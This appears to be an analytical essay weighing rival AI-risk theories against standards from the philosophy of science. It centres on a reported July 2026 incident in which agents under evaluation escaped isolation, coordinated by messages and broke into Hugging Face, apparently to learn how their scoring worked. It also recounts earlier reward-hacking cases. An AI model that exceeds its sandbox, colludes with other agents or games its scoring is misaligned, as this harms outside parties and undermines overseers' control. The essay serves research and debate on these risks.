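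Astronomers twice tried to reconcile Newton's theory with a planet's observed orbit by proposing an unknown planet. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, Urbain Le Verrier worked out where a planet pulling on it would be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of that position. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found.

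Yudkowsky and Soares's theory now includes the idea that a model's niceness is a kind of performance. The supplement draws a new consequence from this, that the niceness should break down in strange or high-pressure situations, but most of its examples were already known when it appeared. To make progress in Lakatos's sense, supporters would have to name an untested situation and correctly predict how often new models will misbehave in it.

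Barnett and colleagues should have to meet the same standard. They claim that developers can make AI safe by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appear, and they cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. This evidence also comes from past models. They don't say what result would show that the method had stopped working, such as a serious problem that returned in three successive models after developers had tried to fix it.

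Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from being fitted to it afterwards, which they call accommodation. William Whewell thought it did. John Stuart Mill replied that successful predictions impress the uninformed, but that a fact bears on a theory in the same way whenever anyone learns of it. Probability theory seems to favour Mill, since the probability of an observation under a theory doesn't depend on when the observation is made.

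But the date can reveal how someone arrived at the theory. In an example by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person correctly calls 99 coin tosses in advance, and another writes down the same 99 results after seeing them. Both then predict the next toss. We should trust the first person much more, because such a run of successes is strong evidence of a reliable method, while anyone can copy down results. Lipton argued similarly that authors who already know the facts may bend a theory to fit them.

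Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, concluded that a known fact can count fully as evidence for a theory if the author didn't use it to build the theory. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over 50 years when Einstein explained it in 1915. It was still strong evidence for his theory, because the theory had no adjustable number that he could have set to get the right answer. The "alien drives" claim is far more adjustable, since almost any unwanted behaviour could count as a sign of such a drive.

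### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides a test of several earlier claims. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents on computer security when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

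The oldest claim of this kind is that AI systems exploit flaws in how people score them, which researchers call reward hacking. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay traced it to a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the program for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot was rewarded for staying on a track, so it drove back and forth along one straight stretch. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting a problem others had already documented.

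| Claim made before July 2026 | What it said to expect | Fit with the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (documented by 1998) | Systems raise their scores in ways their designers didn't intend | Close to the apparent purpose, but no forecast of a break-in or of cooperation between agents |
| Omohundro (2007) | Systems acquire resources and protect themselves, if necessary by breaking into computers | Right about the break-in, but the agents apparently sought information about a test |
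| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Training produces drives nobody intended, with disaster once AI is powerful enough | Compatible, but a quiet July would have been compatible too |
| Barnett and colleagues (2025) | The most plausible risks already have precedents, such as reward hacking | Right about the kind of behaviour, with no forecast of its severity |
| Hägele and colleagues (2026) | Failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal | Poor, since hundreds of agents apparently worked towards the same end |

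None of these claims included a probability that AI agents would attack an outside company by a certain date, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Hägele and colleagues can also fairly reply that one incident, famous because it was so serious, is weak evidence about failures in general.

The incident is evidence against confident claims that current training and isolation would keep agents within their assigned task. It does little to show whether the agents' drives are alien or human, because a person might also try to find out how an examiner awards marks. Both sides had also already mentioned reward hacking. The supplement cites Claude's cheating on coding tasks as a sign of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues treat reward hacking as an ordinary problem that developers can work on.

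The two sides also disagree about whether developers will get a chance to learn from such failures. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when any safety method has to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle period. They compare an AI's position in that period to that of Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world.

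The agents seem to have been in that middle period. They were capable enough to get out of their test environment and do damage, but OpenAI could still act to contain them. But OpenAI's own technical report on the incident doesn't suggest close supervision. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI didn't find that its agents had probably been responsible until the 20th. A pessimist can reply that a week's delay was survivable only because the agents were still weak. Both sides could have expected these events, so the incident gives little reason to switch sides.

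Each explanation of the attack implies something new that researchers could test in a sealed simulation. If the agents broke in because they were trying to score well, telling them exactly how the scoring works should make attempted break-ins much rarer. If they have a general tendency to gain access and resources, the attempts should continue at nearly the same rate and also appear in long tasks that nobody scores.
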